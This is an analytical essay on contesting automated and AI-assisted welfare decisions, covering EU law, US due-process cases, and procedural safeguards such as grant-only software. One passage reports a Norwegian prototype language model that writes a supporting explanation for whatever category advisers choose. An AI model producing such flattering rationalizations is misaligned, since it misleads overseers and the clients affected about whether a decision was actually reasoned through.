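In 2025 the same court ruled on how much a person can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer could demand a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, so that they could understand which of their data was used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how different data would have changed the result.

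Under this standard, disclosing an algorithm does not by itself explain a decision. The source code that Trelleborg had to release would therefore not count as an explanation, even though it was far more than most clients get.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

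In the invented example, a good explanation would be: "The address register lists your ex-partner in your home, so we counted their wages as household income. Without those wages, your income would be below the limit." The client would know at once what was wrong and which document to bring. "Household income too high" would also be true, but it might lead the client to collect their own payslips instead.

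This kind of explanation works best for disputes over facts. If the client and the office disagree about whether a fridge is necessary, there may be no entry to correct. The right to an explanation is also tied to automated decisions, so an office can avoid it if its caseworkers really make the decisions. Ordinary administrative law still requires that office to give reasons, but not necessarily to explain the tool.

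### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap because it also covers tools that only advise. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act treats these uses as high-risk because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, people who apply for such help typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

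The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* show how widely it reads this category:

| What the AI system does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a caseworker whether a client qualifies for a benefit | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants for social housing | High-risk |
| Helps divide limited home-care hours among eligible people | High-risk |
| Flags applications for a person to investigate | High-risk |
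| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular client | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports that the caseworker must also review | Exempt |
| Summarises a conversation that the caseworker attended and can check | Exempt |
| Only chooses which official should handle an application | Outside the category |

A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal for the client, so an office can't avoid the rules by pointing out that a person takes over after the flag.

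The exemption for summaries is less convincing. It assumes that the caseworker can check the draft, but some British social workers only skim theirs, and even a careful reader may miss what a summary leaves out.

For a high-risk system, the office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must be able to understand the output, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse a recommendation. Most public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. These duties depend heavily on the kind of human oversight that Green considers unreliable.

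These duties also don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and moved the start date for the high-risk uses on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A municipality that introduces a benefits tool in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

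Some tools may fall outside the Act because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people. Much of what a rule engine does fits that description, but the amended Act's list of technologies includes expert and knowledge-based systems, so the boundary isn't simple. Article 22 of the GDPR makes no such distinction, so whether a rule engine counts as AI doesn't matter if it refuses a client with no human involvement.

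### A right to an explanation that may not have started

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when an office bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

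This right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help the many clients whose caseworker made the final choice. But AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, stresses how limited the right is. It covers only systems on the list, and the exemptions exclude some of those. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right.

It is unclear whether a client can use Article 86 today. The article is outside the chapter whose main sections were postponed to December 2027, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a municipality could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. A client who wants an explanation now is safer asking for one under the GDPR or demanding proper reasons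 under national administrative law, and can cite Article 86 as well.

### The right to a hearing in the United States

In the leading American case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City could stop a person's welfare payments after giving notice and a chance to object in writing, but it offered a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Someone who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait for a hearing, so the hearing has to come first.

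The court also required that the client know the reasons before the hearing and be able to speak in person, present evidence and question adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial and rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. The court thought written objections were unrealistic for many clients, and it did not trust caseworkers to present the client's side because they had usually gathered the facts against the client. The same concern arises when a caseworker who has approved a tool's recommendation has to relay the client's objection to it.

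The Supreme Court limited *Goldberg* in 1976, when it decided that disability benefits could stop before a full hearing, partly because they do not depend on financial need. *Goldberg* also concerned people who were already receiving help. The Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, although welfare statutes usually give them a hearing after a refusal. The client asking for a one-off payment would have a weaker constitutional claim than someone whose monthly benefit the city wants to stop.

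### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American cases show what courts do when an algorithm contradicts what clients say they need. Both concern state Medicaid programs, not local welfare.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed people with disabilities and used their own judgement to set the hours of home care. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help getting out of bed, using the toilet and eating, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Her condition had not improved, and the nurse who entered the answers could not change the result.

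Other clients told the court that they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes or missed treatments because nobody was there to help. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from applying the algorithm to the clients who had sued. The following year a trial judge struck down the rule that adopted the algorithm, mainly because the state had not properly told the public about the new method beforehand. The judge didn't decide how many hours Dobbs needed, and the state could try another method after proper consultation.

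The lawsuit also revealed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which had mostly lowered the hours of the people affected. An ordinary appeal might not have uncovered this, even if Dobbs had described her daily needs perfectly.

In Idaho, a formula set the yearly care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. Around 2011, many budgets fell sharply. Clients and their guardians said the smaller budgets would not cover care the clients still needed, but the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The clients and guardians sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

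The federal court looked at the substance more closely than the Arkansas courts had. In 2016 it found that the state had built the formula on flawed and incomplete data, so the budgets were arbitrary and violated due process. It also criticised the appeals process. The notices did not explain the cuts well enough, and the state had no proper written standards for deciding when a client should get more, so a client could have a hearing and still not know what they had to prove.

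In both states, a group of clients with lawyers found out more than any of them could have alone. The rulings established that a state can't replace a professional's judgement with a calculation that it adopted improperly or can't justify, but they did not establish that clients are the best judges of their own needs.

### Ramat Gan's invented sources

In March 2026 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a municipality that had used AI to justify a refusal. The parent of a child with special needs had asked Ramat Gan, a city next to Tel Aviv, for school transport. The city refused, citing an education ministry directive and court rulings that did not exist, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Верховный суд запретил государству делегировать ИИ принятие решений по обращениям граждан*.

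The parent pointed this out, but the city carried on. Its court filings also contained invented references. One filing, submitted after the parent's complaint, cited a position that the Supreme Court had never taken. The court ordered the city to pay the parent 30,000 shekels.

Justice Noam Sohlberg considered invented sources especially dangerous in an authority's letters to citizens. Most people who receive a reasoned refusal can't check its legal references, so they accept it and the case never reaches a judge. This parent could check the references and pursued the challenge, so the ruling is little evidence of how many other families gave up after a similar letter.

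Justice Gila Canfy-Steinitz added that handing a decision to an AI platform can amount to an authority unlawfully giving up its power to decide. She did not think a formal human check would fix this. In her view, people must be involved from the system's design and training onwards, they must examine the content of its output, and the person who checks it must be competent to do so.

The reasoning described in the news report is narrower than its headline, which presents the ruling as a ban on delegating such decisions to AI. Canfy-Steinitz referred to certain cases, and the payment concerned a city that had relied on nonexistent sources. This failure also differed from a wrong register entry or a badly chosen risk score, because a generated letter can contain a false legal basis even when the office has all the client's facts right. Asking the client for more evidence would not reveal the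 error.

### New Zealand and Bavaria want to automate more

While courts have been limiting automated decisions, some legislators have been permitting them. In New Zealand, where the welfare system is national, parliament passed a law on 29 May 2026 that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards, as 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports. The law received royal assent on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

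The government's description is more modest than that wording. In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the New Zealand Government promises to automate only straightforward decisions that require no discretion. It expects fewer errors and more time for case managers to see clients, and it points to legal requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight. The ministry has ruled out using generative AI such as ChatGPT under these changes. Some of the benefits are plausible, since a client whose entitlement is obvious gains nothing by waiting for an official to confirm it.

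The critics object to how the law was passed as well as to the powers it grants. Parliament used an urgent procedure, without committee hearings or public submissions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*. In *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt*, the public service union, the PSA, compares the law to Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison is a warning, not evidence about New Zealand's system, which has only just begun. The law took effect in July, and an instrument in force since 4 September adapts nine welfare programmes to it (Ministry of Social Development's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes (Modernisation* (2026)).

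German administrative law generally allows fully automated decisions only where the authority has no discretion. A bill before the Bavarian parliament would let AI make discretionary decisions too, which the state government says include cases in which a child may be in danger. The parliament had not yet voted in early December 2026, and the Greens and the Social Democrats had proposed amendments to reserve such decisions for people, according to a report by the Bavarian broadcaster BR that the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT published in translation.

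Florian Herrmann, who heads the state chancellery, argues that officials already estimate probabilities when they use discretion, such as when they judge whether a child is at risk. He says that AI could do this faster and perhaps more fairly, that it would have to document its criteria, and that people could challenge the result in court.

Mario Martini, a law professor in Munich, replies that the law requires more than a probability. An official has to weigh conflicting interests and consider what a decision will mean for a particular family. Detlef Rüsch, who works in the youth office of the Freising district, gives an example. He once thought a child should be taken from the family, but the colleague who had gone on the visit with him thought the bond between parents and child was too strong. Their manager sided with the colleague, and Rüsch now believes that was right.

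Herrmann is right that officials also make wrong predictions, and one case that ended well can't show how often they do better than a model. But Rüsch and his colleague disagreed about how much weight the bond deserved, which a better estimate of the risk would not have settled. Going to court is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a court generally checks whether an authority used its discretion lawfully and does not make the choice again. If no person weighed the interests, it is unclear what the court would check.

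### What clients can see and correct

A right to challenge a decision is of little use to a client who doesn't know what is in the file. For one part of the dissertation on Rotterdam, Kersing and colleagues interviewed 17 people on benefits in the Netherlands and seven representatives and service providers who work with them. They also analysed nine letters from municipalities and a book by a benefit recipient.

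Most of the recipients did not know what information the municipality held about them or how it used it. Only some knew that the office sorted them into "personas", typical profiles that affected how often they saw a work coach and what help they got. One person had concluded that their situation was too complicated for any persona. Letters announcing a re-examination often left out why the office had selected the client and what information was missing, but warned that withholding information could lead to a fine.

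EU law gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data and to have mistakes corrected. An office that holds a lot of data may ask someone to be more specific, but this can prevent them from using their right to a copy. One recipient asked the municipality for everything it knew about them. The official replied that this was too complicated and that the recipient had to choose a department, but the recipient could not choose sensibly without knowing what data each department had.

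Kersing found that clients coped in four ways. Some tried to satisfy the municipality by taking bags of medicine and doctors' letters to meetings to prove that they couldn't work. Others fought, asking why the office needed each piece of information and insisting on written agreements. A third group withdrew and paid in cash so that officials could not comment on their spending. The rest asked professionals to speak for them. One woman who had phoned the municipality both as a budget coach and as a mother found that officials took her more seriously as a coach.

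These tactics affect later disputes. The client with the doctors' letters and the one who got everything in writing both have evidence ready. The client who pays in cash has protected their privacy but may be unable to prove what they spent. Clients who trust the office least may therefore have the most trouble winning a dispute with it.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Kersing found participants partly through other participants, and people with bad experiences may have been keener to talk. But the sample could also underrepresent bad experiences, because many recipients were too frightened to be interviewed. The researchers turned to representatives for that reason.

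### Complaints, ombudsmen and registers

Clients who don't want to go to court can complain to the office or to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates how public bodies treat people. This costs nothing and requires no lawyer. An ombudsman can ask an office for documents and notice that several clients have the same problem. But ombudsmen can usually only recommend a remedy. In the Netherlands, a complaint also doesn't extend the six-week deadline for objecting, so a client who complains first can miss it and lose the right to a new decision.

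In Trelleborg, the union economist Simon Vinge got much less by complaining to the ombudsman than a journalist got by going to court. But Vinge was asking how the system worked, and an ombudsman may be more effective when a client has a simpler complaint, such as that an office ignores letters.

Public algorithm registers help at an earlier stage by letting a client find out that a tool exists. They describe the tool in general but not what it did with one client's data. They also contain only the information that the municipality has and chooses to publish. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check leaves out how the pilot went, and the municipality that uses Avola had no error rate to publish.

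### Do challenges succeed?

Success rates for appeals against refusals that followed a municipal tool's advice are hard to find, because offices often don't record whether a tool contributed to a decision. For the Personal Independence Payment, Britain's national disability benefit, tribunals have for years ruled for the client in well over half of the cases that reach a hearing. That suggests many first decisions by human officials are wrong, or at least don't survive new evidence. It doesn't mean that most refusals are wrong, because people with weak cases are more likely to give up before the hearing, though many with strong cases give up too.

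*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 legal challenges to algorithms from 19 countries. The cases cover government benefits as well as employment, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice and online platforms. Stewart recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained and how each case ended. A win could be a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

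| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with at least partial access won 101 of 109 finished cases (93 percent), while those without access won 1 of 11 (9 percent). The win rate was slightly lower with full access than with partial access, but only because of six cases against online platforms, which American law protects from liability regardless of the evidence.

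The second percentage is based on only 11 cases. If they were a random sample, the true success rate without access could be as high as about 41 percent. But the open cases can't explain the gap. Even if all 17 open cases without access ended in a win, the rate would be 64 percent (18 of 28), which is still lower than the 72 percent (101 of 140) for cases with access if every open one ended in a loss.

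The bigger problem is that access was not random. Lawyers and regulators try harder to get evidence when they expect to win, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. Stewart also did all the coding alone, and counted borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with good cases. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly explains some of the pattern and does not claim that access causes success.

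The sample also contains few disputes like the one over the bed and the fridge. Stewart warns that the sample may miss administrative appeals, where most welfare clients would start. For these clients, the distinction between an explanation and evidence may be more useful than the percentages. Someone who learns that the tool counted a partner's wages has an explanation, but to win they also need to see the register entry and have something that contradicts it. In a simple factual dispute they may be able to get both within a week, but the clients in Arkansas and Idaho needed the formula, the data behind it and people who could analyse them.

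Challenges to a whole system can take years. MiDAS, a state system in Michigan, falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) calculates that one administrative decision started the system, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev argues that a good appeal procedure makes the office bear some of the consequences of its own mistakes. Without one, clients bear them, and the office has less reason to look for the fault. The argument is based on six American cases and may not hold everywhere, but it fits Ramat Gan, where the city kept citing invented sources until a court made it pay.

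## Which procedures help settle a disagreement?

An appeal can correct a refusal only after the client has received it. By the time an appeal succeeds, the client in the invented example may have slept on the floor for months. A welfare office can also change how it handles the tool's recommendations before it refuses anyone, and it can use the mistakes it finds to look for others.

| Procedure | Where it helps most | Main cost |
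|---|---|---|
| Software may grant but not refuse | Disputed facts about an entitlement | A slower route for people with unusual records |
| Caseworker judges before seeing the recommendation | Disputed need | A few minutes in every case |
| Client sees the records behind the recommendation | Disputed facts | Staff time to read the replies |
| Second caseworker or case conference | Disputed need, exceptions to a ranking | Two or more people's time |
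| Reasons for following as well as departing | Disputed facts and need | Writing time, empty phrases |
| Payment continues during the dispute | Any dispute over help the client already gets | Money the office may not recover |
| Counting overrides and reversed refusals | Faults that affect many clients | Record-keeping, misleading totals |

### Software that can grant but not refuse

Under this rule, software approves an application when the records meet every condition and sends all other applications to a caseworker. An outdated address can then delay a payment, but only a person can refuse the application.

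Norway's national child benefit works this way on a large scale. Since 1998, software at Nav, the national welfare agency, has opened a claim when a newborn enters the population register, according to Larsson and Haldar's *Can Computers Automate Welfare?* (2021). The rules are simple. The child must be under 18, the parent must live in Norway and care for the child, and only one parent can receive the money. Nav tells the parent that the benefit is coming so that they can report a mistake, and caseworkers routinely check new claims for irregularities. If nobody objects, payment starts the month after the birth. Finland has a similar system, but parents there must apply, usually before the birth, and the software decides once the authorities report the birth, according to Kela's *Automatiskt beslut om beviljande av barnbidrag* (2024).

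The Norwegian software misses many eligible parents. In 2019 it found 36,583 recipients, while another 16,840, or 31.5 percent of the total, got the benefit only after they applied. Parents must apply if, for example, the register does not list the mother as a resident, the birth took place abroad, or the father has received child benefit for another child. Foster parents must also apply, and so must single parents who want the higher rate. The register often contains the relevant data but leaves some doubt about who qualifies, and Nav left these cases out to avoid paying the wrong person. The number of parents who must apply has grown since 1998, partly because more foreign workers have come to Norway.

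Parents who have to apply wait longer. Nav's *Barnetrygd* page (last updated in December 2025) promises most automatic grants within two months of the birth. An application takes about three months, or nine if European Economic Area rules apply. Larsson and Haldar, drawing on Larsson's earlier study of the system, *Digitization or equality* (2020), report that many applicants also have to apply several times before they can prove that they qualify.

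Some parents also lose money, because Nav normally pays arrears for at most three months before the application. A mother who wrongly expects an automatic grant and applies ten months after her entitlement began would lose seven months of benefit, even though Nav never refused her anything. At the 2026 rate of 2,012 kroner a month, she would lose 14,084 kroner.

Larsson and Haldar conclude that an automatic benefit can't at once reach everyone eligible, pay only those people, and follow rules written without regard to software. It can do any two, and Norway gave up reaching everyone. Their argument fits this case, but better data would ease the conflict. If the register reliably showed which parent a child lived with, Nav could grant more claims without making more mistakes.

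Software that can only grant applications makes no more automatic grants than software that can also refuse them, as long as the conditions for a grant stay the same. Any extra mistaken payments come from caseworkers who approve applications that the software would have refused. But mistaken automatic grants increase if the office loosens the conditions to reach the people it misses. The recipients then have to notice the mistake and repay the money, which is harder for a family on income support than for most families on child benefit.

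A grant-only rule also needs to cover reductions and stops. Families in the far north of Norway get an extra 512 kroner a month for each child, and Nav's software starts and ends this supplement based on their registered address. A family with an outdated entry could lose it for much the same reason as the invented client. Köhler-Olsen, Fossestøl and colleagues (2026), in *Pålitelig og tillitsverdig digital velferdsforvaltning*, describe worse problems with disability benefit. Software cut payments when employers' reports showed earnings above a limit, but it couldn't distinguish income that should reduce the benefit from income that shouldn't. Nav sent no warning, so people could object only after the cut.

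For some benefits, Nav allows software to refuse applications as well as grant them. In a 2024 notice on automated processing, Nav explains that the software sometimes refuses an application, wholly or partly, and in other cases alerts a caseworker.

An office can also break the rule without noticing if its online form demands a document that the client doesn't have, because the client may then be unable to submit the form. An employee told Köhler-Olsen and colleagues that such a client used to get a refusal and a right to appeal, but now can't send the application. The office therefore has to make sure that incomplete applications also reach a person and end in a decision.

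A rule against automatic rejection achieves much less when help is scarce. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak trained it only on invented data. In three of four real household surveys, its scores agreed fairly well with a standard measure of food consumption, but that measure is also one of the inputs to the scores. Even if the model works as planned, people at the end of the queue will get nothing when the money runs out. For a client waiting for social housing, a low position has the same effect as a refusal.

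### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A caseworker who has already seen a recommendation to refuse may hear the client's account as an excuse. To prevent this, the office can have the caseworker read the application, talk to the client and record a provisional decision before the software shows its recommendation. The caseworker can still change the decision afterwards, but both decisions stay on file.

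A prototype for Nav, described in *Menneske og maskin* (Andresen and Nygaard, 2026), provides part of what is needed to settle a disagreement. Nav's advisers place jobseekers in categories that affect how much help they get. In the prototype, an adviser first selects the relevant facts from a client's file. A language model receives only those facts, so irrelevant details are less likely to influence it. The adviser then chooses a category or asks the model to suggest one, and the software logs any edits.

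Sixteen advisers tried the prototype on fictional clients in four focus groups. They welcomed the overview it gave them, but they did not all select the same facts. Six small teams worked on the case of a single mother whose child's autism made courses and shift work difficult for her, and only three picked out the autism. In one attempt, a team left out her work history, earlier programmes and messages to Nav, and the model put her in the category for people who need the least help.

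In this design, any fact the adviser overlooks is also missing from the model's input, so the model can't detect the omission. The office could avoid this by giving the model the whole file and hiding its answer until the caseworker has recorded theirs, though irrelevant details could then influence the model's answer again.

The focus groups were simulations, and the researchers did not compare different orders of judgement, so the results can't show that judging first improves decisions. Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of order in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in which veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with advice from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. This suggests that judging first would improve a welfare office's decisions if its tool were often wrong, but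 might worsen them if the tool were usually right.

If the tool only selects cases for checking, the office can hide its output altogether from the staff who handle those cases, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does with flagged requests for advances.

At five minutes per case, the extra step would take an office with 2,000 applications a year about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one caseworker's work. It would take less time if software had already granted the simple cases.

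### Showing the client the records

Contestable design means building a tool so that the people it affects can see the grounds for its output and challenge them. For a welfare office, the simplest version is a notice sent before any refusal. It lists the facts that determined the recommendation, the source and date of each, and what evidence would correct a wrong one.

A rule engine can produce this list by rerunning the case with one fact changed at a time. In the invented example, removing the partner's wages would turn the refusal into a grant, so the address entry belongs at the top of the notice. But if the client also had savings above the limit, changing either fact alone would still lead to a refusal, and the test would miss both. The notice therefore also needs to list every condition the client failed.

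Predictive models are harder to contest in this way, because many small contributions can add up to a high score. Correcting errors also doesn't help when a record is true but misleading, as with some records of hospital visits in Allegheny County. In such cases, the client has to be able to add an explanation, and a person has to read it.

Some evidence from Norway suggests that the timing and wording of a notice both matter. When Nav cut people's disability benefit by mistake, they could have pointed out the wrong type of income if it had warned them. The Norwegian parliamentary ombudsman also examined 100 refusals of sickness and disability benefit. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues report that the letters met the legal minimum for reasons but were hard to understand and did not let people judge whether to complain. An office should therefore ask a few clients to read a draft notice and explain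 what they would send in reply. None of this evidence comes from a trial of contestable design, so it can't show how many wrong refusals such a notice would prevent.

### A second caseworker or a case conference

In a dispute over need, a colleague can look at the case again, or several services can discuss it in a case conference. They can also use conferences to make exceptions to a ranking, as in Allegheny County's housing queue.

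A second caseworker helps most if they form their own view. If the first caseworker approves 30 percent of the tool's wrong refusals, and the second independently approves 30 percent of those, only 9 percent get through. If the second instead adopts the first one's conclusion half of the time and judges independently the rest of the time, 19.5 percent get through. The office can reduce this effect by showing the second caseworker the evidence before the first one's opinion. Both may still trust the same faulty register, in which case talking to the client would be more useful than reviewing the same records again.

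The office shouldn't rely on caseworkers to ask for a second opinion. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who had committed to an answer and then disagreed with the AI were less likely to consult a colleague. A fixed rule would avoid this. For example, one caseworker could be enough to grant help, but two would have to agree to a refusal that the client disputes. Like Allegheny's rule that the higher of two scores counts, this favours the client, and it will grant help in some cases that a single caseworker would have rightly refused.

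The evidence for this procedure in welfare is indirect. Allegheny's hotline staff overrode their tool even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, but that does not show that involving a second person improves the decisions.

### Reasons for following the tool

Polish counsellors had to justify changing the computer's profile but not keeping it, so agreeing with the computer was easier. An office can remove this difference by asking caseworkers in every disputed case, whether or not they followed the tool, which fact decided the outcome and how they checked it.

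Köhler-Olsen and colleagues explain that having to give reasons makes officials more aware of what they need to assess, which can make their work more thorough. It also takes time. The argument for requiring reasons both for following a tool and for overriding it is based on this general point, research on accountability and the Polish experience, not on a trial in which only some caseworkers had to justify following a tool.

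Language models could make the requirement almost worthless. When advisers asked the Norwegian prototype to categorise the single mother, it usually chose the second of three levels of help. But when advisers selected the lowest or highest level themselves, the model wrote an explanation supporting their choice. It refused only when the choice directly contradicted the category's description, such as the lowest level for a young woman with mental health and drug problems.

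Andresen and Nygaard built their prototype to help advisers write, so this behaviour is partly a design choice. Still, a fluent explanation from such a tool is poor evidence that anyone thought about the decision. A short note such as "ex-partner's lease seen on 3 March" is better evidence because another person can check it.

### Paying while the dispute is open

If a client objects to the office's plan to stop a payment, the office can keep paying until someone has reviewed the case. This prevents a client who is right from running out of money before the review is finished, though it doesn't settle the disagreement. American law requires continued payment in some welfare cases because of *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

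The cost of paying the benefit during a dispute depends on how long the dispute lasts. Suppose the benefit is €1,000 a month, a review takes three months, the client loses 60 percent of the time and the office recovers half of what it overpaid. The office then loses an average of 0.6 × €3,000 × 0.5 = €900 per dispute, while the 40 percent of clients who win avoid three months without income. If the office decided within one month, its average loss would fall to €300. Longer waits could make the loss larger. In Norway, Nav expects a complaint about child benefit to take ten weeks at the first level and three months at the next.

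If the office keeps paying during a dispute, some clients may object only to keep receiving the money. A quick review limits what they can gain, and paying in the meantime gives the office a good reason to be quick. But clients who lose may end up in debt, so the office has to warn them and let them choose whether to keep receiving payments. First-time applicants have no payments to continue, so the office could offer them an advance or lend them essential goods, such as a mattress.

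The example only illustrates the arithmetic. A municipality would need its own figures on delays, outcomes and recovered money to assess the policy's effects.

### Counting overrides and reversed refusals

For each recommendation, an office can record what the tool advised, what the caseworker decided and why, and whether anyone later reversed the decision. If ten reversals involve the same register, they suggest a fault that no single client could have discovered from their own case.

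*Statistikk 2025* counts complaints about social services by local Nav office. It is published by Statsforvalteren, the state body that handles these complaints in and around Oslo. Statsforvalteren handled 697 complaints from Oslo in 2025, including 131 from the Frogner office and 3 from Ullern. Complaints to the body had risen from about 900 in 2022 to nearly 1,800. The figures don't show which refusals involved a tool, and an office may have few complaints because it serves few people or because its clients don't know they can complain. But an authority that can count complaints by office could also record whether a tool played a part.

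Counting is useful only if somebody acts on the results. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Dag Wiese Schartum, who argues that when a human review reaches a different result from the software, equal treatment requires that the authority change the system. If that is impossible or too expensive, staff must find similar cases by hand. Someone also has to check later that the change was made.

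Counts of overrides and reversals can still miss many mistakes, because they leave out cases in which staff changed the inputs, as in Wisconsin, and clients who gave up. An office should therefore also investigate a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. If it finds 8 mistakes in a sample of 100, the true rate among those refusals is probably between 4 and 15 percent. The municipality that uses Avola could not give even this imprecise an estimate.

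*Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a set of recommendations from AUTO-WELF, a research project in eight countries, proposes two measures that would reach beyond single offices. One is an ombudsman for algorithms, who would collect people's experiences. The other is a public register that would include simple tools and tools that only advise caseworkers. The document reports no test of either measure.

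### Slower decisions, unequal treatment and coached clients

Most of these procedures take longer than accepting the recommendation. Delay harms clients too, including those whose applications everyone agrees on. An office can limit the delay by automating simple grants and reserving the slower steps for cases it might refuse. A similar proposal before Norway's parliament (Stortinget, 2026) would have Nav automate more simple cases so that staff have time for complicated ones. But the office might use the saved time to give each caseworker more clients, as some advisers in Andresen and Nygaard's focus groups feared.

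Giving caseworkers more say can also mean that two clients in the same situation get different answers. In the focus groups, advisers with identical files selected different facts, which gives some reason to worry. A tool that treats everyone alike isn't necessarily fair either, because a rule about registered addresses is harder on people whose addresses are out of date. Shared standards of evidence help with disputed facts. For disputed need, an office can compare how often and why different caseworkers depart from the tool, and discuss the cases they disagree on. Some variation will remain, and people who value consistency over individual fit will reasonably accept fewer exceptions.

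Clients who know what decided a recommendation may also learn what to say. Someone who reads that a partner's wages count could claim that the partner has left. But eligibility rules are already public, and the client would still need a lease or a home visit to support the claim. The risk is greater when a survey ranks people by answers nobody can check, so an office has a better reason to keep the weights of those questions secret. Confident clients would still have an advantage, because advisers and friends pass on what works. Offering everyone help with the application does more than secrecy for clients who don't have such friends.

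### The invented client, step by step

The client from the invented example now applies to an office that uses all these procedures.

1. The client writes on the form that the partner has left and taken the bed and the fridge. The address register still lists two people, but the form accepts the application.
2. With the partner's wages included, household income is above the limit, so the software can't approve the payment. It passes the case to a caseworker and hides its recommendation.
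3. The caseworker phones the client and records a provisional view. The client seems to live alone, needs both items and should get the payment if their income is low enough.
4. The software now shows its recommendation to refuse. The caseworker runs the calculation again without the partner's wages, and the client's income falls below the limit. The decision depends on one register entry.
5. The office sends the client a notice that names the entry and its date and suggests sending the ex-partner's new lease. There is no existing payment to continue, so the office lends the client a mattress.
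6. The client sends the lease. Because no register shows who has the furniture, the caseworker also visits by appointment. There is no bed, no fridge and no sign of the partner.
7. The caseworker checks the remaining conditions. No other scheme covers the goods, and the separation was too sudden for the client to save up. The caseworker approves the payment and records that the lease and the visit contradict the register. The office requires a second caseworker only for refusals, so nobody else needs to review the case.
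8. The office asks the ex-partner to report the move and warns its home care department that the entry is wrong. It then searches for other refusals in which the client reported a separation but the register still listed a partner.

In a version of this case with one fact changed, the partner moved back in a week before the client applied, but without the bed and the fridge. The lease is genuine and still running, so the documents look the same. At the visit, however, the caseworker meets the partner, who confirms that the couple live together again.

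The partner's wages now count, and household income is above the limit. A second caseworker reads the evidence before seeing the first one's conclusion and also decides to refuse. The refusal letter explains that the partner lives in the home, shows how the wages affect the calculation and tells the client how to object. The client still has no bed, so the stated need is real, but the household has enough income to buy one.

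The tool recommended refusal in both versions because it used the same register entry. Its recommendation was correct in the second version only because the partner had come back.
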